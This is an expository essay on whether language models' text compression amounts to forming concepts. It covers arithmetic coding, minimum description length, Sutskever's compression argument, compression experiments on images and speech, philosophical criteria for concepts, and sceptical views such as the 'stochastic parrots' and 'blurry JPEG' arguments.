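# Does compression by language models amount to forming concepts? Evidence on model size, performance and abstraction

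## What compression, abstraction and concepts mean here

A language model is a neural network trained on very large collections of writing to assign probabilities to text. With some further training, it can run a chatbot such as ChatGPT. A good predictor of text can also be used to shorten it, so a language model can serve as a compressor, and the model's file is far smaller than the text it was trained on. Some computer scientists infer that the network must have learned the ideas behind the words. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) traces this view from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who equated comprehension with compression, to Ilya Sutskever, who helped develop today's models and expects good compression to lead to understanding. Other researchers think that the network stores text and statistics about wording, or that it does form categories, though not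 the ones people use.

The dispute tends to mix three claims: that a model compresses text well, that it performs well on tasks, and that it has concepts. Researchers can check the first by counting bits and the second by testing the model. The third depends on what a concept is, which philosophers and psychologists have never agreed on.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

The network reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the philosophical debate, gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might give "be" the highest probability. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and predicts again.

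The network's output depends on its parameters (also called weights), the adjustable numbers on the connections between its units. During training, an algorithm runs the network over the training data, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Large models are often trained on trillions of words. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, which is 7 billion for one version of Meta's Llama 2 and 405 billion for the largest Llama 3.1.

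Training lowers the loss, which is the average surprisal of the next token, measured in bits. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the surprisal is −log₂ *p* bits. This is zero when *p* is 1, one bit when *p* is 1/2, and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. On unfamiliar text, the loss has a minimum above zero because writers have some freedom in how they continue. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, treat this freedom as the entropy of language, an uncertainty that no model can remove.

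A model's training objective does not fully describe what the model does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict the next token does nothing else internally. Chatbots also go through later rounds of training with other objectives. However, an objective that would reward concepts does not guarantee that the network formed any.

### Why prediction is compression

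Claude Shannon linked probability to message length in 1948, and arithmetic coding, from the 1970s, makes that link practical to use. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) uses arithmetic coding to turn language models into compressors. The sender and receiver have the same model, and the sender encodes a text as a single number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a message probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 as each comes up. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, giving each a width equal to its probability. Say the actual first token gets the interval from 0 to 1/2. The sender then divides that interval using the model's probabilities for the second token. The actual second token gets a quarter of it, say from 1/4 to 3/8, and the third token gets an eighth of that, say from 21/64 to 22/64. Every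 binary fraction that begins 0.010101 lies in this last interval, so the sender can encode the whole message as the six digits 010101.

The receiver runs the same model and makes the same first division. Because 21/64 falls in the first token's stretch, the receiver writes down that token, feeds it to the model and makes the next division. Repeating these steps recovers the text exactly.

The widths multiply (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64) and so the costs in bits add up: 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. A sender with no model, for whom each of 50,000 tokens was equally likely, would pay log₂ 50,000 or about 15.6 bits per token, some 47 bits for the three. In general the code for a text *x*₁ … *x*ₙ has length

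Σ −log₂ *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁)

plus fewer than two bits of rounding for the entire message, however long. That sum is the loss, totalled instead of averaged. Lowering the loss and shortening the code are therefore one operation, and Delétang and colleagues describe current training as a maximum-compression objective. The equivalence also runs backwards. From any compressor one can build a predictor, by giving a continuation that adds *k* bits to the compressed file a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, so that even gzip, the common file-compression program, implies a probability for each next symbol.

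Engineers usually compute the loss per token with natural logarithms, so it must be converted before models can be compared with ordinary compressors. Dividing by ln 2 gives bits per token, and dividing that by the average token length in bytes gives bits per byte. A byte of plain English text is one character and takes up eight bits uncompressed. In one of Badger and Neligeorge's comparisons, a model has a loss of 2.6 on web text whose tokens average 3.92 bytes, so it compresses the text to about 0.96 bits per byte. For Wikipedia text, they cite 2.58 bits per byte for gzip and 0.85 for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. On excerpts from the Pile, a more difficult collection, the much larger DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 reach 0.55 and 0.54.

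A language model compresses text several times better than a general-purpose program, but the coder receives only probabilities from the model. A model might give the right token a probability of 1/2 because it stored the sentence, learned how often the token follows the previous two, or inferred what the passage is about. The token's code would be one bit long in each case.

### Three things called compression

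In *lossless compression with a model*, arithmetic coding shrinks the text without changing the model, and the receiver can recover every character. The model's loss measures how far the text is compressed, in bits per token or per byte.

When people say that a model is far smaller than its training data, they are referring to something else, *storage in the weights*, which is the information about the training data that the parameters hold. The natural unit is bits per parameter. A parameter stored as a 16-bit number can hold at most 16 bits, and Millière and Buckner cite work finding that models' capacity to memorise is also bounded in practice. Nobody can in general reconstruct the training data from the weights, so this compression, if the word fits, is lossy.

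Finally, a *compressed representation* is an internal state of the network that keeps some information about the input and discards the rest. As the model processes a sentence, each layer turns it into long lists of numbers, and researchers can try to estimate how many bits of uncertainty about the input remain once those numbers are known. Measures of this kind, such as mutual information, concern the information the state keeps, which can't be reliably judged from the length of the list. Badger and Neligeorge point out that a token that fits into 16 bits becomes a vector that takes up thousands of bits inside the network. They also built autoencoders with a bottleneck, a narrow internal state that a passage must pass through before the network reproduces it. In one design, a passage of 512 tokens passes through 128 numbers. At eight bits each, that is 1,024 bits, or two per token, and the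 network restored the text less accurately than versions without the bottleneck.

A network can compress in one sense without compressing in another. A network that had memorised a telephone directory would code it in almost no bits, but its weights would be full of names and numbers, and its internal states would have to keep every subscriber distinct. A network that reduces film reviews to "favourable" or "unfavourable" has a highly compressed representation but could not reconstruct the reviews from it. Inferring compressed representations from low loss therefore requires a further premise.

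### Counting the cost of the model

The six-bit message above assumed that the receiver already had the model. The principle of minimum description length charges for it. Of all the models one might use for some data, the principle prefers the one for which the length of the model plus the length of the data coded with it is smallest. In symbols, with *L* for length in bits, *M* for the model and *D* for the data, the quantity to minimise is

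L(M) + L(D|M)

and *M* compresses *D* if this total is below L(D), the length of the data written out raw. Queloz and Beckmann explain the two terms through Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. The laws belong in L(M). The starting position of each planet, and whatever deviates from the laws, belong in L(D|M). A model that is too crude leaves a large remainder, while one elaborate enough to include each error of measurement saves nothing, since the errors have merely moved from the second term to the first. With a truly random string there is nothing to save anywhere.

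For language models the first term can be enormous. Delétang and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. When they added the model itself, at two bytes per parameter, the total was about fourteen times the size of the original text. But the model's size is fixed, so it matters less as the amount of text grows. If the 8.9% held for more text of the same kind, the model and compressed text together would be smaller than the original text after about 15 gigabytes, and smaller than gzip's output after about 60. Training collections are far larger than that.

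Prequential coding is another way to measure description length. The receiver gets the training script instead of the parameters. Both sides start from the same untrained network and train it on the text as it arrives, so the total length is the length of the script plus the loss accumulated during training. Delétang and colleagues note that networks with a great many parameters compress better by this measure, but the model has to be trained twice, once to encode and once to decode. The length of a model's description therefore depends partly on the method used to describe it, and an argument based on the number of parameters alone has to take this into account.

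The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. No procedure can compute it for every string, so minimum description length uses a restricted class of models whose lengths can be counted. The Solomonoff predictor, the corresponding ideal for prediction, mixes the forecasts of all possible programs and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ. Its code for any text is at most ℓ bits longer than the code that program would produce alone, so the guarantee has the same two parts, program length and remaining surprise. No machine can run this predictor, and the guarantee applies to trained networks only as far as they approximate it.

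### Surface patterns and abstraction

A short description shows that the data have regularities and that the model captures some of them, but not which ones it captures. A surface pattern is a regularity in the wording itself, such as "pepper" often following "salt and". Abstraction means treating different cases alike because of a property or relation they share, whatever their wording.

In a grammar test that Millière and Buckner describe, for example, a model is given "The keys to the cabinet" and should make "are" more probable than "is". Agreeing with the nearest noun works in most sentences but fails in this one, because "cabinet" is singular. A model that passes on many such sentences, with unfamiliar nouns and varying distances between subject and verb, is responding to whether the subject is singular or plural, a property not tied to any particular word. Both methods lower the loss,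 and because the simpler one already works on most ordinary text, researchers cannot tell from a good average loss which one the network relies on.

A model memorises when it stores information about particular training examples beyond what the general regularities of the data would supply. It generalises when it succeeds on cases not seen in training by using regularities that hold beyond the training examples. A model can generalise using surface patterns alone, provided the new cases resemble the old. The more careful sceptics in Millière and Buckner's survey take this view of language models. They accept that models do more than recite, but argue that models interpolate between familiar examples and become unreliable where the training data give little support.

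### What would count as a concept

The standard view in cognitive science, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is that a concept is a mental representation, one of the parts from which thoughts are built. A rival tradition, with roots in Wittgenstein, identifies concepts with abilities. Having the concept CAT, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), might mean being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Other philosophers regard concepts as abstract objects, the meanings of words, but they still need to explain what it takes for a person or a machine to grasp one. Several working criteria underlie these views, and in practice a system can meet some without meeting others.

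The oldest criterion for having a concept is correct sorting. On the classical theory, a concept is a definition, so someone who has the concept BACHELOR can check whether a given case is a man and unmarried. Sorting is easy to test, but the classical theory has a poor record because philosophers have found hardly any definitions that survive counterexamples. The usual example is the search for a definition of knowledge.

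Psychologists also objected that the classical theory does not explain why membership seems to come in degrees. People judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and are quicker to agree that an apple is a fruit. Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s made such effects central to the study of concepts, and researchers have since used typicality to test models. According to the prototype theory that grew out of her work, something falls under a concept if it has enough of the relevant properties. This theory fits quick judgments better than considered ones. Most people, including children, insist that a dog is still a dog after a surgeon has altered it to look like a raccoon. The theory also has trouble explaining how concepts combine. People expect a pet fish to be brightly coloured, though neither the typical pet nor the typical fish is.

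The philosopher Gareth Evans required that concepts recombine freely, which he called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, if they have the concept G, and that *b* is F, if they can think of *b*. A thought that could only occur whole, like a stock phrase, would contain no concepts. *Varieties of the generality constraint*, by Clapp and Duhau, shows that the constraint can be read in many ways, depending on what kind of ability it requires, what counts as entertaining a thought, and how many of the possible combinations a thinker must manage (for example, whether they must be able to think that Caesar is a prime number). Human beings fail the constraint if every point is read strictly, but almost anything meets it on a loose reading. Evans conceded that it might be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately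 conforms".

Machine-learning researchers test something close to Evans's requirement under the name of compositional generalisation. They train a network on artificial sentences in which a certain word occurs only as a subject, then test it on sentences where that word is the object. In the results that Millière and Buckner review, standard transformers are nearly perfect at putting known words into known structures but fail almost completely when the structure is new, for instance when phrases nest more deeply than in training. Later work traced part of that failure to quirks in the benchmarks' notation for meanings, and performance improved significantly once researchers removed them. These results are poor if Evans's requirement is read strictly, but respectable if it is read loosely.

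The last criterion is that a concept plays a role in inference. On conceptual role semantics, an account of meaning associated with Ned Block, a concept gets its content from its connections with other concepts: what counts as a reason for applying it and what follows from applying it. The account is attractive for language models because text is full of such connections, and Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that models learn conceptual roles from text without contact with the world. Millière and Buckner write that it remains unclear whether statistical correlations amount to the inferential roles Block had in mind or only simulate them. Block's version also required links to perception and action, which a text-only model does not have in any straightforward sense.

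Suppose a system sorts descriptions of animals into birds and non-birds without error, even for penguins and bats, but can do nothing else with the category. If it is told that all the birds on an island carry a virus and is then given a description of a penguin from the island, it cannot conclude that the penguin carries the virus. This system has the concept BIRD by the sorting criterion, and by the graded criterion too if it is surer of robins than of penguins. It fails the recombination criterion because it cannot combine BIRD with VIRUS or anything else, and it fails the inference criterion because it cannot conclude anything from the fact that an animal is a bird. It meets only one of the two requirements of the abilities view, which asks for both discrimination and inference. Similarly, two researchers could accept all the same measurements of a language model and still disagree about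 whether its compression amounts to forming concepts, if they use different criteria.

Some philosophers conclude that the word "concept" covers several kinds of thing. Pluralists hold that prototypes, theories and other structures each perform some of the functions of concepts, and Edouard Machery has proposed dropping the notion altogether. On either view, a model might have some of these structures and lack others. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) questions the assumption that a mind either possesses a concept or does not, and proposes a measure, based on information theory, of how fully it possesses one.

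Whatever the criterion, one has to decide whether behaviour is enough evidence that a model meets it. Millière and Buckner use a distinction from cognitive science between performance, what a system does on a task, and competence, the underlying capacity. A model can succeed because the test items were in its training data, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to the capacity being tested. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) make a more radical argument, drawn from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, that no finite record of correct use determines which rule the user follows. The bird sorter's perfect record fits the rule "is a bird", but it fits equally well a rule that gives the same answer for every animal so far and a different one for the next. More test items of the same sort will not help much, so they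 propose tests of abstraction and recursion that extend the domain in a principled way. As Kripke intended, the argument applies to people as well, so it counts against treating benchmarks as proof rather than against machines in particular.

The alternative is to examine a model's internal states. On the account that Millière and Buckner draw from naturalistic philosophy of mind, a state that represents something must carry information about it, and the system must use that information in its later processing or behavior. It must also be possible for the state to misrepresent. If a frog's detector fires at bees as well as flies, for example, we can call its response to a bee a mistake only if we have an account of the detector's function. Millière and Buckner find converging evidence that language models represent features of syntax in this sense, but regard representation of the world beyond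 text as more contested. They see no agreed way to settle such disputes, partly because researchers interpret the same evidence using unstated assumptions about meaning and representation.

A definition that can guide experiments has to draw on several of these traditions. On one such definition, a concept is an internal representation that groups cases by a shared property, can be combined with others, and is used by the system in new cases. Sorting alone is not enough, so the bird system does not qualify. A system does not have to form every combination that the strictest reading of Evans's constraint would allow, or give typicality ratings that match human ones, so a model could have concepts that differ from ours.

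## The case that good compression requires concepts

In *Epistemology as Information Theory* (2005), the mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote, "Understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" He was writing about scientific theories, not neural networks. He treats a theory as a computer program and the facts as its output, and measures the size of both in bits. Some program can always print the facts, because a program can contain them. Chaitin credits Leibniz with noticing that such a theory is useless, since it is as complicated as the facts. A theory explains facts only if it is much shorter than they are, and random facts have no shorter program. In *The Halting Probability Omega* (2006), Chaitin says the best theory is the smallest program that computes the data, and asks how anyone could be sure of having it.

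Ray Solomonoff had approached the question through prediction in 1964. Compared with any other program, his ideal predictor, described earlier, needs at most as many extra bits as that program's length, however long the text becomes. Suppose a program of a billion bits could predict human writing as well as any program can. Over ten trillion tokens, Solomonoff's predictor would need at most a billion extra bits, or 0.0001 bits per token. In the long run, then, an ideal compressor predicts about as well as a program that models how the text was produced.

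Marcus Hutter, who built a general theory of artificial intelligence on Solomonoff's predictor, started the Hutter Prize in 2006 for "compressing human knowledge". The prize's test file, enwik9, is the first billion bytes of a March 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, the same gigabyte that Llama 2 compressed to 8.9% of its original size. Delétang and colleagues, whose paper Hutter co-wrote, put the prize fund at 500,000 euros and credit him with the principle that a model that compresses well also generalises well.

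### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever applied these ideas to language models while he was chief scientist of OpenAI. He gave his best-known example in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023, a machine-made transcript edited by Alan Thompson). In the example, a model reads a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces the name of the culprit, which the model has to predict. A model that relies only on which words usually follow "the murderer is" will spread its probability over many names, and as Queloz and Beckmann put it, guessing "the butler" will not do. To give the right name a high probability, it seems the model must have kept track of who was where, who lied and who had a motive.

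Sutskever generalises from the novel to all text, which he calls "a projection of the world". What people write depends on what they think, feel and want, and on what has happened to them. He argues that a network that predicts their words accurately must therefore represent some of this, and that more accurate predictions require finer detail. He made the same argument in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2023), when Patel suggested that a model trained on human text could only match people. Sutskever replied that prediction is statistics, but that compressing those statistics requires understanding what in the world produces them. In a Stanford eCorner talk, *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he described prediction as the way to "operationalize understanding", that is, to make a vague notion measurable.

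The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Lower loss means a shorter code for the text.
2. Surface patterns shorten the code only up to a point. After that, a shorter code needs a representation of what produced the text.
3. Training a large network to lower its loss finds such representations.
4. These representations are concepts.

If all four premises are true, a model that compresses text well enough has concepts. The argument only concerns compression beyond what surface patterns allow, so gzip is not a counterexample. Premise 1 follows from arithmetic coding, as long as the code length doesn't include the size of the model, but the other three need evidence.

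Sutskever's favourite evidence is the "sentiment neuron", which OpenAI researchers found before they built the first GPT model. They trained a small LSTM, an older type of network, to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. Once it predicted well enough, one of its units tracked whether the review was positive or negative. This makes sense as compression, since angry and happy customers go on to write different things.

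He offered a more mathematical version in a 2023 lecture, of which *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* gives a transcript. The puzzle he wanted to solve was why training on one objective, predicting raw data, should help with a different one, such as classifying it. Let X be a large collection of raw data, let Y be the data for a task, and let C stand for compressed length. A good compressor that receives both files together should do at least as well as it does on each separately:

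C(X, Y) ≤ C(X) + C(Y)

Any saving comes from structure that the two files share. If X is a library of English prose and Y is a set of labelled reviews, a compressor that has found the difference between praise and complaint in X can use it to shorten Y. The ideal compressor is the shortest program that prints both files, and it uses every regularity in X that helps compress Y. But if X is random or unrelated to Y, even this compressor gains nothing from X.

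As evidence, Sutskever pointed to iGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2020 to predict images one pixel at a time. The researchers used a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal states, to test whether those states carried information about what was in the picture. The probe was more accurate on models that predicted pixels better. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, iGPT came close to matching the best comparable methods of the time. This is good evidence that pixel prediction can make object categories easier to read from a network, but it does not settle whether the network used those categories to make its predictions.

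### What a text model did with images and sound

If good compression depends on finding general structure, a strong text compressor might also compress other kinds of data. Delétang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with several models. The largest was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022 trained on websites, books and computer code. They prepared a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, photographs and speech. They cut a patch of 32 by 64 pixels from each ImageNet photograph, turned it grey and laid the pixels end to end to make a string of 2,048 bytes. They cut the speech, which came from the LibriSpeech collection of audiobook recordings, into pieces of the same length, each a small fraction of a second.

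Chinchilla reads only text, so the team converted every byte to one of the 128 ASCII characters by dropping its last bit, which they stored separately and counted in the compressed size. A patch of sky thus reached the model as a string of letters, digits and punctuation marks. The model predicted each string from left to right, and an arithmetic coder used the predictions to compress it. Nothing carried over from one string to the next.

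According to the paper's abstract, Chinchilla compressed the images to 43.4% of their raw size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, a format designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3%. The paper's main table has somewhat weaker figures for Chinchilla, 48.0% and 21.0%, but the order is the same. The comparison below uses the main table, with the better of two settings for each conventional program. LZMA2 is the general-purpose method in the 7-Zip program, and the small transformer is a network the team trained only on Wikipedia.

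| Compressor | Images (% of raw size) | Speech (% of raw size) | Images, model included | Speech, model included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | 58.5 | 32.2 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 60.9 | 30.3 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| LZMA2 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| Small transformer (3.2 million parameters) | 215.8 | 228.2 | 216.5 | 228.9 |
| Chinchilla (1 billion) | 62.2 | 24.9 | 262.2 | 224.9 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion) | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |

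LZMA2 slightly outperformed both specialised formats, so they did not set an especially high bar on this material. Still, Chinchilla beat all of them on data of a kind that it had probably never seen. (Delétang and colleagues think it possible, though unlikely, that some websites in the training data contained images or audio written out as text.)

The last two columns give what the paper calls adjusted rates, which include the model's size in the compressed total, as in the earlier Llama 2 example. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so one gigabyte of photographs becomes more than 140 gigabytes. By Chaitin's standard, a theory 140 times as long as its facts explains nothing. Defenders can reply that nobody built Chinchilla for those photographs, and that its size should be spread over everything it can compress. If the rates in the table held for more data of the same kind, Chinchilla would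 overtake PNG after about 1.3 terabytes of images and FLAC after about 1.5 terabytes of speech. The reply is fair, but it changes the claim, because the raw rates show only that the model predicts well once someone has it, not that it is a short description of anything.

The adjusted rates also reverse the usual ranking of models. Delétang and colleagues found that each amount of data has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters add more to the total size than they save. With its own size included, the small transformer compressed the gigabyte of Wikipedia to 17.7%, against 23.0% for LZMA2, helped by having trained on the first tenth of that same file. But it more than doubled the size of images and speech. A network can therefore compress an encyclopedia very well, even with its own size counted, and have learned nothing that carries over to other material.

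Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's success to in-context learning, meaning that the model picks up the regularities of a sequence as it processes it, without any change to its parameters. The compression rate improved along each sequence, as expected if the model was adapting. A strip of grey pixels has many simple regularities. Neighbouring pixels tend to be about equally bright, and the pixel directly above the current one always lies the same number of places back. A predictor that uses these regularities can compress a photograph of a dog better than PNG does without recognising that it shows a dog.

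The team also asked Chinchilla to continue images from the left half of each row. The results were incoherent, though less noisy than those from gzip, and its continuations of speech tended to loop. These results suggest a general ability to find order in unfamiliar sequences, but not concepts of what the pictures showed. Defenders can reasonably call this ability a kind of abstraction, since the order has nothing to do with what the characters mean in English. The ability also grew with model size, as the smaller Chinchilla could not match PNG on images.

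Models can also use context in place of stored knowledge when they read ordinary text. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to answer questions on health, economics, law and psychology, with eight documents attached to each question. When more of the documents came from the right subject, the models did better on new questions that came with supporting documents and worse on questions that came with none. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained tiny networks on tasks such as turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, with worked examples in front of each problem. The more examples the networks had in training, the more easily wrong examples misled them at test time, but this did not happen on arithmetic with the last digit of a number. Both ways of solving the task lower the loss, so we cannot tell from a low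 loss whether a model has stored a rule or works it out from what it has just read.

### Rare distinctions barely change the loss

Sutskever's novel shows why a further shortening of the code is hard to interpret. Suppose the book has 100,000 tokens and 32 characters. A model that has not followed the plot might give each name a probability of 1/32, so the culprit's name costs it 5 bits. A model that has solved the mystery pays almost nothing. Solving it therefore saves 5 bits on one token in 100,000, which lowers the average loss by

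5 / 100,000 = 0.00005 bits per token.

The loss of 2.6 in the earlier web-text example is about 3.75 bits per token, and identifying the murderer would reduce a loss of that size by about one part in 75,000. A second model that couldn't identify the murderer could compress the book equally well by predicting commas slightly better. If one token in twenty is a comma, it would only need to save a thousandth of a bit on each.

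Defenders have two good replies. First, small savings add up over a large collection of text. In ten trillion tokens, a distinction that matters once in 100,000 tokens matters 100 million times. If it saves 5 bits each time, it saves 500 million bits in total, or about 60 megabytes. Under minimum description length, the distinction is worth including in the model if it takes up less space than that. Second, training adjusts the parameters in response to errors on particular tokens, not just the average error. A token that takes 5 extra bits to encode leads to a larger correction than one that takes an extra thousandth of a bit.

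The second reply is that concepts are useful in many places. A model that can represent motives and lies can use those representations throughout the novel, and in news reports, court records and family letters as well. This is the strongest point in the argument's favour, because it explains why a network trained to save bits might learn a general representation instead of thousands of separate rules. The reply works best for common concepts such as *motive* and is much weaker for distinctions that matter only in a narrow area of medicine or law, even though an error there could be serious.

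These replies explain how a network could learn rare distinctions, but a low average loss doesn't show which ones it has learned. To find out, researchers need tests in which the answer depends on the distinction, such as a mystery whose solution could not have appeared in the model's training data. The novel is a weaker test than it seems, because the training data might include reviews that reveal the ending, or the model might have learned that authors often make the least suspicious guest the murderer.

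### Whether training finds the short code

The ideal compressor of Solomonoff and Chaitin is uncomputable, so training could not reach it. The shortest program might also take far too long to run. For example, a short description of the world's physics could in principle generate everything people write, but running it would be impractical. A network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a rough shortcut may work better than an accurate model of how the text was produced. Weather forecasters, for instance, made useful predictions with rules of thumb long before they could simulate the atmosphere.

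In the lecture, Sutskever replies that it is enough to move towards the ideal. A neural network with many layers is a small computer, and training searches among the programs that this computer can run. Larger networks can run more programs, so they should come closer to the ideal. He admits that the argument still involves "waving of hands" and that the behaviour of GPT models can be explained without the theory, because a model that has learned the conditional distribution of text on the internet will continue whatever pattern it is given. According to *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, a forum post about the talk, someone in the audience objected that the order of the data matters in training a network but has no counterpart in Kolmogorov complexity. This is a real difference, because two networks that see the same data in different orders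 can end up with different programs.

Experiments on small networks give the reply some support. In grokking, a network first gets every training example right while failing on new ones, then much later in training suddenly succeeds on the new ones too. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* measures the complexity of such networks by how far a lossy compressor can shrink them. Complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they began to generalise. Training can therefore move a network from a long solution to a shorter and more general one. But the long solution came first and already gave perfect accuracy on the training data, so success on that data did not by itself require the general solution.

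Sutskever has since become more cautious about how far training gets. In his second interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he still described training text as the world projected by people onto text, but said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said a teenager has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows far less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but who may well have a worse career than a gifted classmate who practised for 100. His complaint was partly that companies may choose tasks for later training that resemble the benchmarks. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that larger scale will keep bringing improvements, but that "something important"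 will still be missing. He doubts whether present methods reach the kind of understanding he had in mind in 2023, which leaves open whether sufficiently good compression would require it.

### From a good representation to a concept

Even a perfect predictor might not have concepts in every sense of the word. Solomonoff's predictor would foresee the murderer's name if any reasonably short program could, but it does so by taking a weighted average of all programs' predictions, so no single state in it need stand for the murderer or the motive. The mathematics guarantees good predictions but doesn't specify how the predictor is organised inside. Good predictions may be enough for someone who identifies concepts with abilities, but the definition adopted earlier requires an internal representation that groups cases, combines with other representations and is used in new cases.

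The sentiment neuron meets part of this definition. It grouped reviews by a property that no single word determines, and nobody had supplied the category. Sutskever's account does not establish whether the network could combine sentiment with other representations, for example to represent that a reviewer liked a camera but disliked its strap. He also said in the lecture that the compression theory does not explain why networks arrange information so that a simple linear probe can read it, and he thought the reason must be "deep and profound".

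Colours are harder for the sceptic to explain. In the conversation with Huang, Sutskever pointed out that networks trained only on text still learn that red is more like orange than like blue. He thinks that information about the visible world slowly leaks into text, and that a model trained on trillions of words can collect enough of it. If a concept gets its content from its connections with other concepts, these networks have a fair start on a concept of red. But writers also use "red" and "orange" in similar sentences, about sunsets, autumn leaves and warning signs, and a model could get the ordering right from those habits of wording alone. To test whether a model has learned more than that, one could invent a name for a shade between red and yellow and see whether the model can identify which paints would make it and which fruit it resembles.

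## The case that compression leaves only stored text and surface patterns

Sceptics think that patterns in wording explain most of what language models do, however well the models compress. Such patterns could, for example, place red near orange. But sceptics disagree about what a network keeps from its training data, so evidence against one sceptic's view may not count against another's.

### Form without meaning

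Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argue that a model trained on text has no access to meaning. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, but the training data contain only the forms. People also speak to convey something to a listener, whose beliefs they keep in mind, and nothing in a model's training corresponds to this. Bender and colleagues conclude that a language model is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" based on how likely the forms are to combine. They call such a system a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance).

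This view holds that readers supply the meaning themselves, because we are so used to working out what a writer had in mind that we do it even when there is no writer. One example is a long answer in which GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, described the career of a Russian mercenary leader. The answer stays on topic and reads like an encyclopedia entry, but on this view its coherence comes from the reader.

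Bender and colleagues draw their behavioural evidence from BERT, a Google model that set records on tests of language understanding. The wording of some test questions accidentally gave away the answer. Bender and colleagues cite experiments that removed these cues, and conclude from the results that the models had not understood the questions.

If this view is right, models should succeed where the wording suggests the right answer and fail where it suggests a wrong one. A model that reliably followed an instruction's meaning even when familiar wording suggested a different response would refute that prediction. No test score could refute the claim that models lack communicative intent, because that claim is based on how they were trained. But the definition of a concept adopted earlier does not require communicative intent, so a system could lack it and still have concepts. The premise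 that form carries no meaning is also disputable. If part of a word's meaning is its role among other words, as Piantadosi and Hill hold, then text contains some meaning.

### A blurry copy of the web

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, starts with a faulty photocopier. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house with three rooms, labelled 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three were labelled 14.13. To save space, the copier's software stored similar patches of the image only once, and it had treated the three labels as identical. The wrong labels were sharp, so the error was hard to spot without the original.

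Chiang thinks ChatGPT works similarly. It keeps the gist of the web, loses most of the exact wording, and fills the gaps with plausible text. Its fabrications correspond to the wrong room sizes. It also paraphrases, whereas a lossless copy would reproduce the exact words. We take paraphrase as a sign of understanding in students, so we assume the model understands too.

Chiang accepts much of the argument from compression. He says the best way to compress a file of a million sums is probably to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. But GPT-3 had not done this. It almost always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but with five digits its accuracy fell to 10%, and its mistakes suggested that it did not carry the 1. Most of the sums it got right do not appear on the web, so Chiang thinks it had learned a superficial approximation of arithmetic rather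 than memorized the answers.

This version predicts that accuracy will fall as problems move away from the training examples, even when the same rule solves them all. A model that could add numbers of any length without running a calculator program would refute it for arithmetic. GPT-3's failure is weak evidence about the much better models that followed. Saving a JPEG repeatedly makes it worse, so Chiang would also give up the analogy altogether if models wrote text good enough to train their successors. This would test the text's quality more than whether models form concepts, since a company could keep only the best outputs.

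Kelly, in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing*, identifies a more specific loss. Compression keeps what recurs, such as the usual form of a citation, but loses the link between a particular claim and its source. A model can therefore write "according to Smith (2019)" because those words fit, whether or not Smith found any such thing. Kelly allows that larger models will be more accurate, so accuracy alone could not refute him. His argument is a good reason to check a model's references, but a weaker reason to doubt that models form concepts, because people also keep concepts long after forgetting where they learned them.

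### Skill bought with data

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill is the wrong measure of intelligence because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. He thinks deep-learning models interpolate, fitting a smooth surface through their training examples and doing well on new cases that fall between them. Sutskever made a similar complaint when he compared models to an over-practised student.

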